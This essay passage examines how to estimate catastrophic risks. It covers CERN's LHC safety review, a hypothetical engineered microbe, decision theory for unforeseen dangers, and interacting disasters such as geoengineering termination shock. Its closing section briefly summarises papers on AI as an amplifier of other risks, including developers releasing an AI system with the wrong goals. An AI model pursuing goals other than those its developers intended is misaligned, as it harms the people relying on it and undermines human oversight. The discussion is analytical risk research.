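Some remarks by CERN's physicists make the problem look worse. John Ellis, who helped write the official assessment, told a magazine in 2010 that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion". When a colleague praised him for never mentioning the word "probability" in a talk on the subject, he replied, "Absolutely." CERN's chief scientific officer said in 2007 that staff had instructions to describe the probability of disaster as zero.

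A more charitable reading is possible, because Ellis thought that cosmic rays had already settled the matter and accepted that CERN had a duty to show its reasoning. The officials also feared that journalists would misunderstand any probability above zero, and quantum mechanics gives a tiny probability to almost anything, even a pen falling through a table. Johnson replies that the critics had a specific mechanism in mind and were not appealing to quantum flukes, which seems right.

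Johnson's claim that CERN stopped relying on Hawking radiation after 2004 is less convincing, because Ellis and colleagues still expected any black holes to evaporate before reaching the detector walls. But *The Black Hole Case* is right that Ellis and colleagues oversold the rest of the argument. They presented the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although Giddings and Mangano had said they could not guarantee that the Earth would trap every kind of black hole.

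Outsiders had no stake in the LHC, but they often lacked the relevant expertise. The best-known critic, Otto Rössler, had trained in immunology and made his name in chaos theory. He calculated that a black hole might destroy the Earth slightly more than five years after the first full-energy collisions. A German expert on gravity reviewed his work at CERN's request and found it invalid.

Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to join the debate well before the experiment began. Ord and colleagues recommend that opposing teams take turns criticising each other's work, and Ord later recommended opposing teams again when discussing Trinity. This wouldn't remove anyone's loyalties, but it would give each team a reason to look for the other's mistakes.

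### What a second argument is worth

Independent people help to catch mistakes in a safety argument, and using several independent arguments limits the damage from any mistakes that remain. Ord and colleagues admire the 2008 paper for this reason. For the LHC to be dangerous, black holes would have to lose their electric charge without evaporating, even though the process that removes charge closely resembles the one that causes evaporation. They would have to lose their charge because charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. The evidence from white dwarfs would also have to be wrong.

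Even so, they thought the case for switching on the machine was incomplete. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent, which they considered too bold to assume without further argument.

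This calculation is probably too hard on the paper, because it treats several separate safety arguments as one. If "flawed" means that one of them contains a serious error, the others usually still hold, and the 0.15 per cent limit seems easy to meet. If it means that all of them have failed, 1 in 10,000 seems much too high a probability.

That answer depends on the defences failing independently, and Kent had warned in the Brookhaven case that they might not. The limits drawn from the Moon and the stars also used some theory, so unexpected physics could undermine both kinds of argument at once. Giddings and Mangano reduced this problem by basing their account of how a black hole would grow on the behaviour of matter at larger distances, which physicists have tested well. But nobody can show that the defences are completely independent. Mangano once put the chance that a particular white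 dwarf would have survived, if dangerous black holes were possible, at less than 10^-40, but the chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument is far greater.

The regulator could ask for a second argument about the microbe. A different team might point out that soil bacteria have swapped genes for billions of years without ending life on Earth, much as physicists pointed to cosmic rays. Suppose this argument, if sound, also implies a risk of 1 in a million, and that if the original report is flawed, this argument has a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed too. The chance that both are flawed is then 1 in 1,000. If the chance of extinction in that case is still 1 in 1,000, the total risk is about 2 in a million, down from 11 in a million.

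Most of that improvement would disappear if the new team took its figures for gene transfer from the first team's laboratory, because one bad measurement could then ruin both arguments. The comparison with nature might also have a gap like the one Dar and colleagues found in the argument from the Moon, since wild bacteria have never carried this set of genes. Both reports would also omit any danger that neither team had thought of.

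## Allowing for dangers that nobody has described

However many teams check the microbe's safety report, they can check only the dangers on their lists. Before 1942, no list of what might go wrong with an atomic bomb would have included igniting the atmosphere. The regulator may well suspect that the list of the microbe's dangers is incomplete too, but acting on that suspicion is harder because nobody can say what is missing.

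### A missing entry is not a zero

The standard theory of rational choice, which Leonard Savage set out in 1954, starts from a table. Each row is an option, each column is a way the world might turn out, and each cell gives the result. The decision-maker assigns a probability to every column, multiplies the value of each result by its probability, and adds up the products for each option. Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, point out that this method handles ignorance about which column is true only if the columns cover everything that could happen. Many attempts to improve the theory keep that assumption. For example, someone unsure about an untested coin can put the chance of heads "between 45 and 55 percent", but heads and tails are still the only columns.

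Leaving a column out differs from including it with a probability of zero. Neither adds anything to the total, but people in these two positions respond differently to news. Before Teller raised the idea of ignition, Bethe had given it no probability at all. Once he considered it, he called it impossible, which amounts to a zero. Someone who holds a zero would bet against the event at any odds, and under the usual rule for learning from evidence, no amount of evidence can raise that probability. Someone who has never thought of the event has no odds to offer, but a single question can lead them to assign some. The economists Karni and Vierø build this difference into their model in *Reverse Bayesianism*. A zero becomes a positive probability when people discover that an action can lead to a consequence they already knew about, but they have to expand the table when they discover a new consequence.

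### An entry for "something else"

One obvious remedy is to add a column for "something else", which decision theorists call a *catch-all*. The regulator would list famine, poisoned water and so on, then assign a single probability and a single value to everything not listed.

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, doubt that this makes sense if "something else" means literally every other way the world might be. To know what the column contained, you would need some idea of the full set of possibilities, which you lack. They accept a more modest version, in which the column stands for whatever a particular person suspects they have left out. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the catch-all against the charge that it is defective, and describes discovery as learning to distinguish possibilities that were previously grouped together. The regulator does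 not need to settle this dispute, because the modest version is enough to record that the agency suspects omissions and how worried it is about them.

Steele and Stefánsson apply the idea to geoengineering with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might prefer to go ahead under every listed outcome and still refuse, because the unlisted outcomes seem too likely and too bad. They show that this refusal is compatible with maximising expected value, because the policymaker's calculation includes the unlisted outcomes as one more possibility.

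They also suggest a test for the probability given to that column. Suppose you are planning a day at the beach, and you give sun a 40 per cent chance, cloud 40 per cent and other weather 20 per cent. If you expect to raise the 20 to 30 once you have worked out what the other weather was, you should raise it now, unless you have reason to distrust your later judgement. Likewise, if officials expect to be more worried about the microbe in ten years, they should be more worried now.

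There is good evidence that people underestimate the chance of causes missing from a list. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be to blame. People who saw six main causes gave "all other problems" about 8 per cent. Another group saw only three of the six. On the first group's figures, they should have given "all other problems" about 47 per cent, but they gave it 14 per cent. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake. If safety reviewers behave similarly, they will be too confident that a list of dangers is complete.

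### How often to expect a surprise

A naturalist collecting butterflies can't name the species still to be found, but can estimate how likely the next specimen is to belong to a new one. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, shows how this kind of estimate can represent a person's beliefs about novelty in general. In the best-known version, the chance that the next trial produces something new is

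(α × kinds of outcome seen so far + θ) / (trials so far + θ)

Here θ reflects how strongly the person expected novelty at the start, and α (0 ≤ α < 1) reflects how much each past surprise raises their expectation of another. If α is 0 and θ is 1, the formula becomes a rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. Under that rule, the chance of something new after 19 trials is 1 in 20.

Suppose that agencies have already released 19 engineered soil microbes, of which 12 died out and 7 spread harmlessly. Then a twentieth poisons earthworms, which nobody had considered. De Morgan's rule gives these chances for the next release:

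| Outcome | After 19 releases | After the earthworms |
|---|---|---|
| Dies out | 60% | 57% |
| Spreads harmlessly | 35% | 33% |
| Poisons earthworms | Not on the list | 5% |
| Something else | 5% | 5% |

With α at 0.5 instead of 0, "something else" would start at 10 per cent and rise to about 12 per cent after the earthworms. Twenty releases are too few to show which value is better. The formula also treats the trials as alike, so the order of the results doesn't matter. That assumption is more plausible for butterflies than for inventions, because engineers keep trying new things. The formula also gives only the probability that something new will happen, and something new could be harmless.

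### When the surprise arrives

In the table, dying out is 12/7 times as likely as harmless spread both before and after the earthworm possibility is added. Karni and Vierø (2013) named the rule that keeps such ratios fixed "reverse Bayesianism". Under this rule, when a new possibility appears, the probabilities of the old ones all fall by the same proportion.

The rule seems right in simple cases. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who thinks tonight's foreign film is twice as likely to be in German as in French, and who has considered only thrillers and comedies. Realising that it could also be a drama is no reason to change that ratio. But the rule fails when the new idea affects the evidence for the old ones. In another of their examples, you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, entering your best friend's house, and conclude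 that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests they might be planning your surprise birthday party. An affair now looks less likely compared with their being just good friends, because you have another explanation for what you saw.

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general rule for how people should adjust their beliefs when they think of something new. This matters to the regulator because the dead earthworms might mean that the microbe survives in places where everyone expected it to die out, and then the old estimates would be wrong too. So when somebody finds a new danger, the people who write the safety report have to recheck its existing entries as well as add a new one.

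### How bad an unlisted danger might be

The regulator also has to decide how bad "something else" would be. A common shortcut is to assume that it would be equally good or bad whatever the regulator decides, so it can be ignored. Bordley (1993) objects in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events* that an unforeseen event often closely resembles a foreseen one, and would then affect each option much as the foreseen event would.

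Bordley instead proposes ranking features by how much they matter to the decision, finding the listed events that share the top-ranked features with the unforeseen event, and averaging the harm they would do. Suppose a new blight resembles two listed ones in spreading through soil and attacking grain. If one listed blight would kill 100 million people and the other 2 million, the regulator would count the new one as killing 51 million. In practice, this means raising the probabilities of the listed disasters to cover unlisted ones that resemble them.

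This seems a sensible way to handle ordinary surprises, but it is a poor guide to the worst ones. An average can't be worse than the worst event in it, so if the list leaves out extinction, the estimate will never be as bad as extinction. If an event resembles nothing on the list, Bordley returns to the shortcut of ignoring it.

### Whether catastrophes have usable probabilities

These methods all put a number on "something else". Sceptics think that even some of the dangers on the list have no usable number. In 1937 John Maynard Keynes wrote that there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" for matters such as a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King extend this to pandemics, nuclear annihilation and "our subjection to robots". They think we can "talk only in terms of stories" about such things,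 and that giving them probabilities misleads people.

Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, calls deep uncertainty an incoherent idea for practical policy. The argument follows Milton Friedman, who held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. New Yorkers may say that nobody can estimate the probability of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but they still take the train to work, which they presumably wouldn't do if they thought an attack was likely. A policymaker who does nothing about a danger is also acting on an implicit judgment of how likely it is.

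A more formal version of the argument relies on actual bets. Suppose you pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. You will lose 20p whatever the weather. Only someone whose prices obey the laws of probability is safe from this kind of trap, known as a *Dutch book*. Proponents conclude that a rational person must have probabilities. The argument assumes that a rational person will always take one side of a bet, which many critics find far-fetched. Phillips-Robins replies that even if you can refuse a bet, you can't avoid deciding whether to cross the road.

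Bordley gives a better reason for refusing. If something unforeseen could happen, "rain" and "no rain" don't cover every case that matters to the person buying the tickets. They might reasonably decline both tickets because of what they could lose in a case nobody has described, much as people back away from an offer that looks too good to be true. Bordley concludes that betting arguments don't apply when unforeseen events are possible. The argument doesn't show that probabilities are useless, and Bordley still uses them.

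Friedman's point about choices nobody can avoid is right, but it proves less than Phillips-Robins suggests. A choice only sets a limit on someone's probabilities, and it does that only if we know what rule they were following. The microbe's expected deaths equal the 10 million lives saved when the chance of extinction is 1 in 800. So a regulator who goes by expected deaths and approves the microbe has shown only that they put the chance below 1 in 800, which could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a trillion. A regulator who refuses anything that could possibly cause extinction has shown only that they put the chance above zero.

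Kay and King go too far in the other direction. After hearing a frightening story about the microbe, the regulator still has to judge whether the chance of it coming true is above or below 1 in 800. The philosopher Jon Elster asked whether anyone would act on a political scientist's estimate of the chance that Norway will be a democracy in 3000. The difference between 58 and 62 per cent shouldn't affect anyone's decision, but it would be reasonable to act on the belief that the chance is not as low as one in a million. For catastrophes, a wide range of probabilities, with reasons, is often the most that anyone can defend. Phillips-Robins comes close to this position, recommending that agencies calculate but also make a case in words whenever the result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

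### Bostrom's urn

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, representing beneficial technologies, and some have been grey, representing those with mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, and Bostrom attributes this largely to luck.

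According to Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and governing itself. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. Some black balls would be dangerous because of how people used them, as nuclear weapons would have been if anyone could make one in a kitchen. Others would cause devastation by accident, as the Trinity test would have if a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The soil microbe's unlisted dangers are mostly accidental.

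The past draws do not show that future ones will be safe. Suppose humanity has drawn 1,000 balls, none of them black. De Morgan's rule puts the chance of a new colour on the next draw at 1 in 1,001, but it gives only an even chance of getting through the next 1,000 draws without one. The figure of 1,000 is also made up, since nobody knows whether to count the transistor and the microchip as one ball or two. If the true count is 100, the chance for the next draw is about ten times higher.

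Survivorship bias weakens the record further, since a draw that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it. This effect is limited, though, because Bostrom's definition of devastation includes a catastrophe that kills 15 per cent of the world's population, which most people would survive and remember. The clean record is therefore evidence that the milder black balls are rare, but much weaker evidence about the ones that leave no survivors.

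The past is also a poor guide if the kinds of things people invent are changing. People have been inventing things for thousands of years, but they have only recently invented any that could alter a virus or the climate. The image of the urn also leaves out that inventors can look for dangers before they create something. The physicists at Berkeley did this, and a safety report is an imperfect way of doing it.

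### Inventing disasters on purpose

An agency can also try to imagine dangers that nobody has yet described. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this for advanced AI. It sorts disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined, with the aim of moving as many as possible out of the last group. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price unlikely losses, then estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The agency combines these estimates with what it already knew, publishes the result and commissions another story.

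American insurers already do something similar under a law on terrorism insurance. In one official exercise, they were asked to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium went off at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. No such attack has happened. The exercise was mainly about damage, whereas Carpenter and colleagues also want an estimate of probability.

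They recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent of each other. That seems wise, because people who have spent weeks on a story will tend to believe it. Adding detail also often makes a story more convincing, even though it makes the story less probable. The chance of that exact bomb on that exact corner is almost zero, so the exercise is useful only if the underwriters can generalise from one story to a whole class of attacks.

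Carpenter and colleagues' evidence is a mathematical model in which the process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than relying on past events alone. But they assume that nobody forgets an imagined disaster and that the stories contain everything the underwriters need. The model can't show how many real disasters a team of writers would have thought of in time.

Sinclair-Desgagné (2023), in *Mining for Unknown Unknowns*, suggests a more mechanical search that needs only a spreadsheet. You list things in the rows and properties in the columns, mark which things have which properties, and study the blank cells. If a known thing has a known property that nobody has connected with it, that pairing must be one of the blanks. The Castle Bravo designers could have made such a table, with a row for lithium-7, a column for "adds to the explosion" and a blank where they met.

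That example benefits from hindsight. A table of 100 substances and 100 properties has 10,000 cells, most of them blank, and the method doesn't show which blanks are dangerous. The table also won't contain a property that nobody has conceived of, although the blanks may offer clues. Sinclair-Desgagné says it "remains to be seen" whether the scheme will be fruitful in practice.

### Protection that doesn't depend on the list

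In 2015 the Swedish philosopher Karim Jebari proposed borrowing methods that engineers routinely use to protect people against unidentified failures. Engineers make a bridge several times stronger than their calculations require, and they put independent barriers one behind another. Both measures can work without anyone knowing what will go wrong. If the Castle Bravo team had prepared for an explosion three times as large as predicted, they would have been ready for the actual explosion even without understanding lithium-7.

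Jebari's last barrier against human extinction is a set of underground refuges that are isolated, self-sufficient and always occupied. The people inside could survive and rebuild after many kinds of disaster, including some that nobody had foreseen.

Safety margins have long worked well in bridges and aircraft. But a margin helps only when an unexpected danger is a larger version of one the engineers planned for. The margin in the Trinity calculation, for example, covered only the reaction the physicists had studied.

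Nobody has tested a refuge of the kind Jebari describes, and the closest trial was not encouraging. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a huge greenhouse in Arizona, for two years. Over the first 16 months, oxygen fell from about 21 per cent of the air to about 14 per cent, and the managers had to pump in more from outside. Microbes in the rich soil were using up the oxygen, a danger nobody had foreseen, and the concrete was absorbing the carbon dioxide they gave off, which hid the cause.

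Even a reliable refuge would affect the regulator's calculation less than one might expect. If it worked in half of all cases, it would halve the chance of extinction, but the nearly 8 billion people outside would still die in every case. Almost all of the refuge's value therefore lies in the later generations it would make possible.

### Whether unknown benefits cancel unknown harms

A supporter of the microbe could reply that the list of benefits is incomplete too. The microbe might do some good that nobody has imagined, or even save humanity from a later disaster. If nobody knows anything about the missing harms or the missing benefits, perhaps the regulator should treat them as cancelling out and decide by the listed harms and benefits.

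For most decisions, such as whether to drop a pencil, that is reasonable. But it depends on having no reason to expect more unknown harm than unknown benefit, and with the microbe there is a reason. The world's soils already feed 8 billion people, and an unplanned change to something that works is more likely to damage it than to improve it. An unexpected benefit would also have to be enormous to offset extinction, so a cure for one disease wouldn't be enough. And if the release waits for a few years of tests, most of the unknown benefits will still be available afterwards, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction.

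History gives some support for expecting unforeseen harm, though less than cautious people tend to claim. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that a policymaker might expect the worst from geoengineering because the unforeseen effects of major technologies have often been damaging. But they also mention the scientists who first linked computers in the late 1960s, when hardly anyone foresaw that people would one day carry most of human knowledge in their pockets. Refusing the microbe could also have unforeseen effects, such as a war caused by hunger.

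*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) takes this line of thought much further. It argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant, can't tell which of two strategies is better, because the considerations they are missing could easily outweigh the ones they know. *The Train to Arbitraryland* replies that it is unclear where our understanding becomes too coarse to trust. Anyone would know not to press a button that was guaranteed to cause an overall catastrophe. The regulator's question is harder than whether to press that button, but much narrower than which strategy is best for the whole future. The asymmetries in the microbe case seem enough to justify some allowance for unlisted harm, though they don't show how much.

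### How much to allow for the microbe

Allowing for possible flaws in the safety report's reasoning raised the estimated chance of extinction from 1 in a million to about 1.1 in 100,000. The regulator then adds an allowance for unlisted dangers, unless it already counted omissions among those flaws. The table shows the effect of a small allowance and a large one.

| Allowance for unlisted dangers | Total chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
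|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 in 100,000 | 88,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1 in 100,000 | 168,000 |
| 1 in 500 | About 0.2% | 16 million |

A regulator who goes by expected deaths would still approve the microbe under the small allowance but would refuse it under the large one, because the expected deaths would then exceed the 10 million lives saved.

The allowances are easier to compare when each is split into the chance of a surprise and the chance that a surprise would kill everyone. De Morgan's rule gave a 5 per cent chance of a surprise after 19 earlier releases. At that rate, an allowance of 1 in 100,000 means that 1 surprise in 5,000 would cause extinction, and an allowance of 1 in 500 means that 1 in 25 would.

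The regulator could defend 1 in 5,000 by pointing to the record, but there are good reasons to go higher. New drugs, pesticides, crops and imported species have surprised people many times, probably thousands, and humanity has survived every time. That record has the same survivorship problem as the urn, though, and the microbe is also more dangerous than most of these things, because it copies itself, could reach every field on Earth and would be almost impossible to recall.

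But 1 in 25 is 200 times higher, and general unease doesn't justify a figure that high. The regulator would need evidence about this particular microbe, such as unexplained crop deaths in sealed trials. It would also count as evidence if every new reviewer found another serious danger that the report had left out, because there would probably be more to find.

The regulator doesn't need an exact figure. With a 5 per cent chance of a surprise, expected deaths exceed the lives saved only if more than about 1 surprise in 40 would kill everyone. A regulator who refuses any risk above 1 in 100,000 has already rejected the microbe, so doesn't need to judge whether the proportion is that high.

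## Adding up many risks and working out how they interact

The microbe's chance of causing extinction came to 2.1 in 100,000, including the small allowance for unlisted dangers. That figure is for this release in isolation, but more applications will follow, other agencies are approving other technologies, and the world already runs some risk of nuclear war and pandemics. Somebody has to add these risks up and check whether any of them makes another worse.

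### Adding independent risks

Ten activities, each with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, might seem to carry a 10 per cent chance between them. That is slightly too high, because it double-counts the cases in which two of them go wrong. It is easier to work out the chance that all ten turn out safely. If none affects the others, this is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or 90.4 per cent, which leaves a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. For n independent risks, each with probability p, the formula is

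P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The formula also works for a single risk that people run repeatedly. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to 9.5 per cent over a century. Multiplying the annual risk by the number of years gives nearly the same answer while the total is small. Over 1,000 years, however, it would give 100 per cent, whereas the formula gives 63 per cent.

*Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics* (Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to schemes for cooling the planet, which might have to run for a century or more. If the chance of a permanent breakdown is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of one within a century is about 10 per cent. This rises to about 39 per cent at 0.5 per cent a year, and about 63 per cent at 1 per cent a year.

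The formula gives the wrong answer when the uncertainty is about a fixed fact. Suppose some danger is equally likely to be imaginary or real, and carries a risk of 0.2 per cent a year if it is real. The average risk is 0.1 per cent a year, as before, but the total over 1,000 years is only 43 per cent, because there is an even chance that the danger never existed.

### When one risk changes another

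Suppose a severe pandemic and a breakdown of the world grain trade each have a 2 per cent chance of happening in the next few years. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.04 per cent, or 1 in 2,500. But a pandemic could close borders and keep dockworkers at home. If it raised the chance of a trade breakdown to 30 per cent, the chance of both would be 0.6 per cent, 15 times as high.

How the link between pandemics and grain-trade breakdowns affects the chance of *at least one* disaster depends on where the 2 per cent for the grain trade came from. If it comes from past breakdowns, it already includes those that pandemics caused. Breakdowns at other times must then be rarer, so the chance of at least one disaster falls. If the 2 per cent applies only when there is no pandemic, the link raises the overall chance of a breakdown above 2 per cent.

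| | Both happen | At least one happens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.04% | 3.96% |
| Linked, each still 2% overall | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| Linked, grain trade rises to 2.56% overall | 0.6% | 3.96% |

Someone who looks only at the chance of any disaster would therefore see no change, or even an improvement. That would be a serious mistake if people could survive either disaster alone but not both together. They might survive a pandemic if grain still arrived, or a grain shortage if enough people were well enough to farm and share out what was left. In that case, the chance of catastrophe is the figure in the first column, which has risen 15-fold.

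Links between risks can also reduce the harm. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double Catastrophe*, give the example of a nuclear war during intense global warming, when the smoke would lower temperatures from a higher starting point.

### How risks become linked

Sometimes two failures have a common cause. The Fukushima nuclear plant had power lines from outside and diesel generators in case the lines failed. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off the outside power, and the tsunami it caused flooded nearly all the generators. Multiplying the two failure rates together would have made losing both seem less likely than it was, because that calculation assumes the failures are independent.

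One disaster can also set off another. The 1906 San Francisco earthquake started fires that burned for three days and did most of the damage. It broke the water mains too, so firefighters had little water.

A disaster may also weaken people's defences against an existing danger. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa from 2014 to 2016, many people could not get treatment for other illnesses or were afraid to seek it. Alyssa Parpia and colleagues estimated that this led to about 10,600 extra deaths from malaria, HIV and tuberculosis in the three worst-hit countries, nearly as many as Ebola itself caused.

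Remedies can also create new risks. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people. The chlorofluorocarbons that replaced them were neither flammable nor poisonous, but the stability that made them safe in a kitchen also let them reach the ozone layer and damage it. Some of their replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too.

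### The geoengineering double catastrophe

Baum and two colleagues worked out in detail the best-known example of interacting catastrophes, which involves *stratospheric aerosol injection*. In this form of geoengineering, aircraft would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to block a little sunlight. This would be quicker and cheaper than cutting emissions, but it would leave the greenhouse gases in the air. The particles fall out within a few years, so somebody would have to keep spraying.

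If the spraying stopped, the warming it had offset would return quickly, an effect called *termination shock*. In the simulations that Baum and colleagues cite, temperatures rise by about 2°C per decade, ten times the rate when they wrote. This gives everyone a strong reason to keep spraying, so Baum and colleagues ask what could stop it against people's wishes.

In one scenario, a broad group of countries cools the planet by spraying aerosols into the atmosphere while emissions keep rising, so the warming masked by the spraying grows every year. Then a pandemic or a nuclear war kills a large part of the world's population, and the spraying stops because nobody can continue it. The catastrophe would have to be worse than either world war, because both of those left major industrial countries able to run such a programme.

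Most of the survivors live in isolated farming regions. As their fuel and fertiliser run out, they go back to working the land by hand. People lived that way for most of history, and these survivors could probably manage it too if the climate stayed the same.

Instead, temperatures rise by several degrees within a couple of decades. A few very hot days at the wrong time can ruin a harvest. Farmers can't tell what to plant, because conditions keep changing and the scientists who might have forecast them are gone. Even if they knew which crop would grow, they might not have the seed. Baum and colleagues think the survivors might adapt and rebuild, but they can't rule out a worldwide failure of food supplies that ends in human extinction.

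Smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would first cool the planet sharply. Survivors would then face rapid warming as both the smoke and the reflective particles cleared.

Climate models support the rate of warming in this hypothetical scenario, but there is almost no research on how a badly damaged society would cope with it. Baum and colleagues call their own account "a crude attempt".

### How likely a sudden halt is

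Parker and Irvine (2018) reply in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* that the danger is much smaller than most writers assume. Stopping the spraying would cause a shock only if it had been offsetting more than a few tenths of a degree of warming and did not resume for many months. After one month, 92 per cent of the particles would still be in the air, and it would take over eight months for half of them to disappear. Any capable country with spare aircraft could take over the spraying in that time.

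Money is also unlikely to be the obstacle. Parker and Irvine assume that a very large programme would cost $50 billion to set up and $12.5 billion a year to run. They calculate that either China or the United States could pay for it alone with less than 1 per cent of its output, even if its economy had shrunk by 70 per cent. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21 per cent.

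This is a good answer to worries about terrorism, recessions and regional wars, but a weaker one to worries about global nuclear war, because money would not help much if the airfields were gone and the pilots were dead. Parker and Irvine accept that such a war could cause a double catastrophe. They add that losing modern farming or medicine, which societies depend on anyway, would also make any global disaster worse.

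Backup aircraft would make a sudden halt to the cooling less likely, but any halt that still happened would almost certainly come during a global calamity. Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, treat this as a latent risk, one that stays dormant until another shock triggers it. They consider the risk negligible if countries act together and use only a little cooling.

### Deciding whether to spray

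Baum and colleagues reduce the decision to comparing the chance that ordinary warming permanently destroys civilisation with the chance of a separate catastrophe that civilisation would have survived if the spraying had not also stopped.

Suppose that over a century the first probability is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a war or pandemic large enough to stop the spraying everywhere is 1 in 20. If sudden warming would make 1 in 25 of those otherwise survivable disasters unsurvivable, spraying adds a risk of 1 in 500 to remove one of 1 in 1,000. If the proportion is only 1 in 100, the added risk is 1 in 2,000, and spraying is the safer choice. Nobody has the evidence to say which proportion is closer to the truth.

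The comparison also implies that if warming alone is very unlikely to end civilisation, people should put up with it, however much they suffer, to avoid a small chance of irreversible collapse. Baum and colleagues doubt that people would manage this, and suggest it might be better not to develop the technology at all, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. But warming might be harder to survive than this reasoning assumes. In a later article, Baum describes projections in which heat and humidity across much of the world's land would sometimes exceed what the human body can survive without air conditioning.

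The comparison assumes that the first catastrophe is equally likely with and without spraying. Baum and colleagues admit that this could be wrong in either direction. A cooler world might have fewer wars, or countries might go to war over who controls the temperature.

Using an economic model published in January 2026, Estrada and colleagues argue that governments would probably turn to spraying because they had failed to cooperate on emissions, and that the same failure would make it hard to keep a spraying programme going for a century. In the model, if nobody cuts emissions and a halt could be abrupt, spraying does more good than harm only when the chance that the programme fails is below about 0.5 per cent a year.

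Expected losses are largest when the chance of failure is about 3 per cent a year. If the chance is higher, the programme tends to fail early, before it is offsetting much warming, and so does less damage than it would by failing later.

Estrada and colleagues call their numbers illustrative. Their model counts only the damage from warming, not the damage from whatever war or pandemic stopped the spraying, so it does not cover the full double catastrophe. Luhn interviewed the economist Gernot Wagner about the study for *Termination shock could make the cost of climate damage even higher*. Wagner said that solar geoengineering "is riskier than it looks at first glance", but he still wanted more research on it.

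Standard climate scenarios don't help much with this problem because they leave out economic shocks and sudden policy changes (Sanderson, Baur and colleagues, 2026). These omissions hardly matter for greenhouse gases, to which the climate responds slowly. But the climate responds to spraying within a few years, so one election or financial crisis could affect temperatures directly.

### Research on polycrisis

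Researchers now often use the word *polycrisis* for several crises that interact and do more harm than they would separately. *The Causal Mechanisms of Global Polycrisis* (2023) called the term still "a buzzword with little substantive content", and researchers have since tried to give it more substance.

Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Shocks and polycrises* (2025) describes a study by Louis Delannoy and colleagues of shocks between 1970 and 2019. They collected records of floods, earthquakes, epidemics, banking crises, industrial accidents, armed conflicts and other shocks in 175 countries, and counted how often two of them struck the same country in the same year. Such pairs became more common until about 2000, then levelled off or declined. This doesn't fit the view that crises are becoming increasingly interconnected.

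The data show only that shocks coincided, not that one caused another. Better record-keeping may explain some of the trend. Shocks also coincide more often when they become more frequent, even if they are unrelated. If two independent risks both rise from 2 to 4 per cent, the chance of both happening quadruples, from 0.04 to 0.16 per cent. The study also had to leave out the severity of each shock, because the records were too inconsistent. Most of the shocks were far smaller than a global catastrophe, so the study provides little evidence about how the worst disasters would interact.

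Other researchers look for weaknesses that could link future crises. The Cascade Institute (2025) lists slow trends that could create such links, including closer contact between people and wild animals, and a food supply that depends on a few species and long trade routes. In *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Beard and Hobson (2024) describe a shift in focus away from single overwhelming disasters like Noah's flood. One chapter of their book compares the locations of volcanoes with those of important factories and transport routes, and argues that even a modest eruption in the wrong place could do harm around the world. The trends and volcanoes are real, but the global crises they might cause are still hypothetical.

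### Artificial intelligence as an amplifier

Several recent papers argue that AI could make other dangers worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies this argument to nuclear war. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack, which is one reason countries hide missiles in submarines. If AI made these submarines easy to find, a surprise attack would become less risky for the attacker, and every nuclear power would have to plan for losing its weapons. A race to build the most advanced AI would also leave governments less time to calm a crisis or negotiate.

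*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a longer hypothetical chain, in which an AI race increases international tension and an authoritarian regime then uses AI to hack another country's autonomous weapons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how the dangers of AI make one another worse. For example, pressure to release systems quickly makes developers more likely to release one with the wrong goals.

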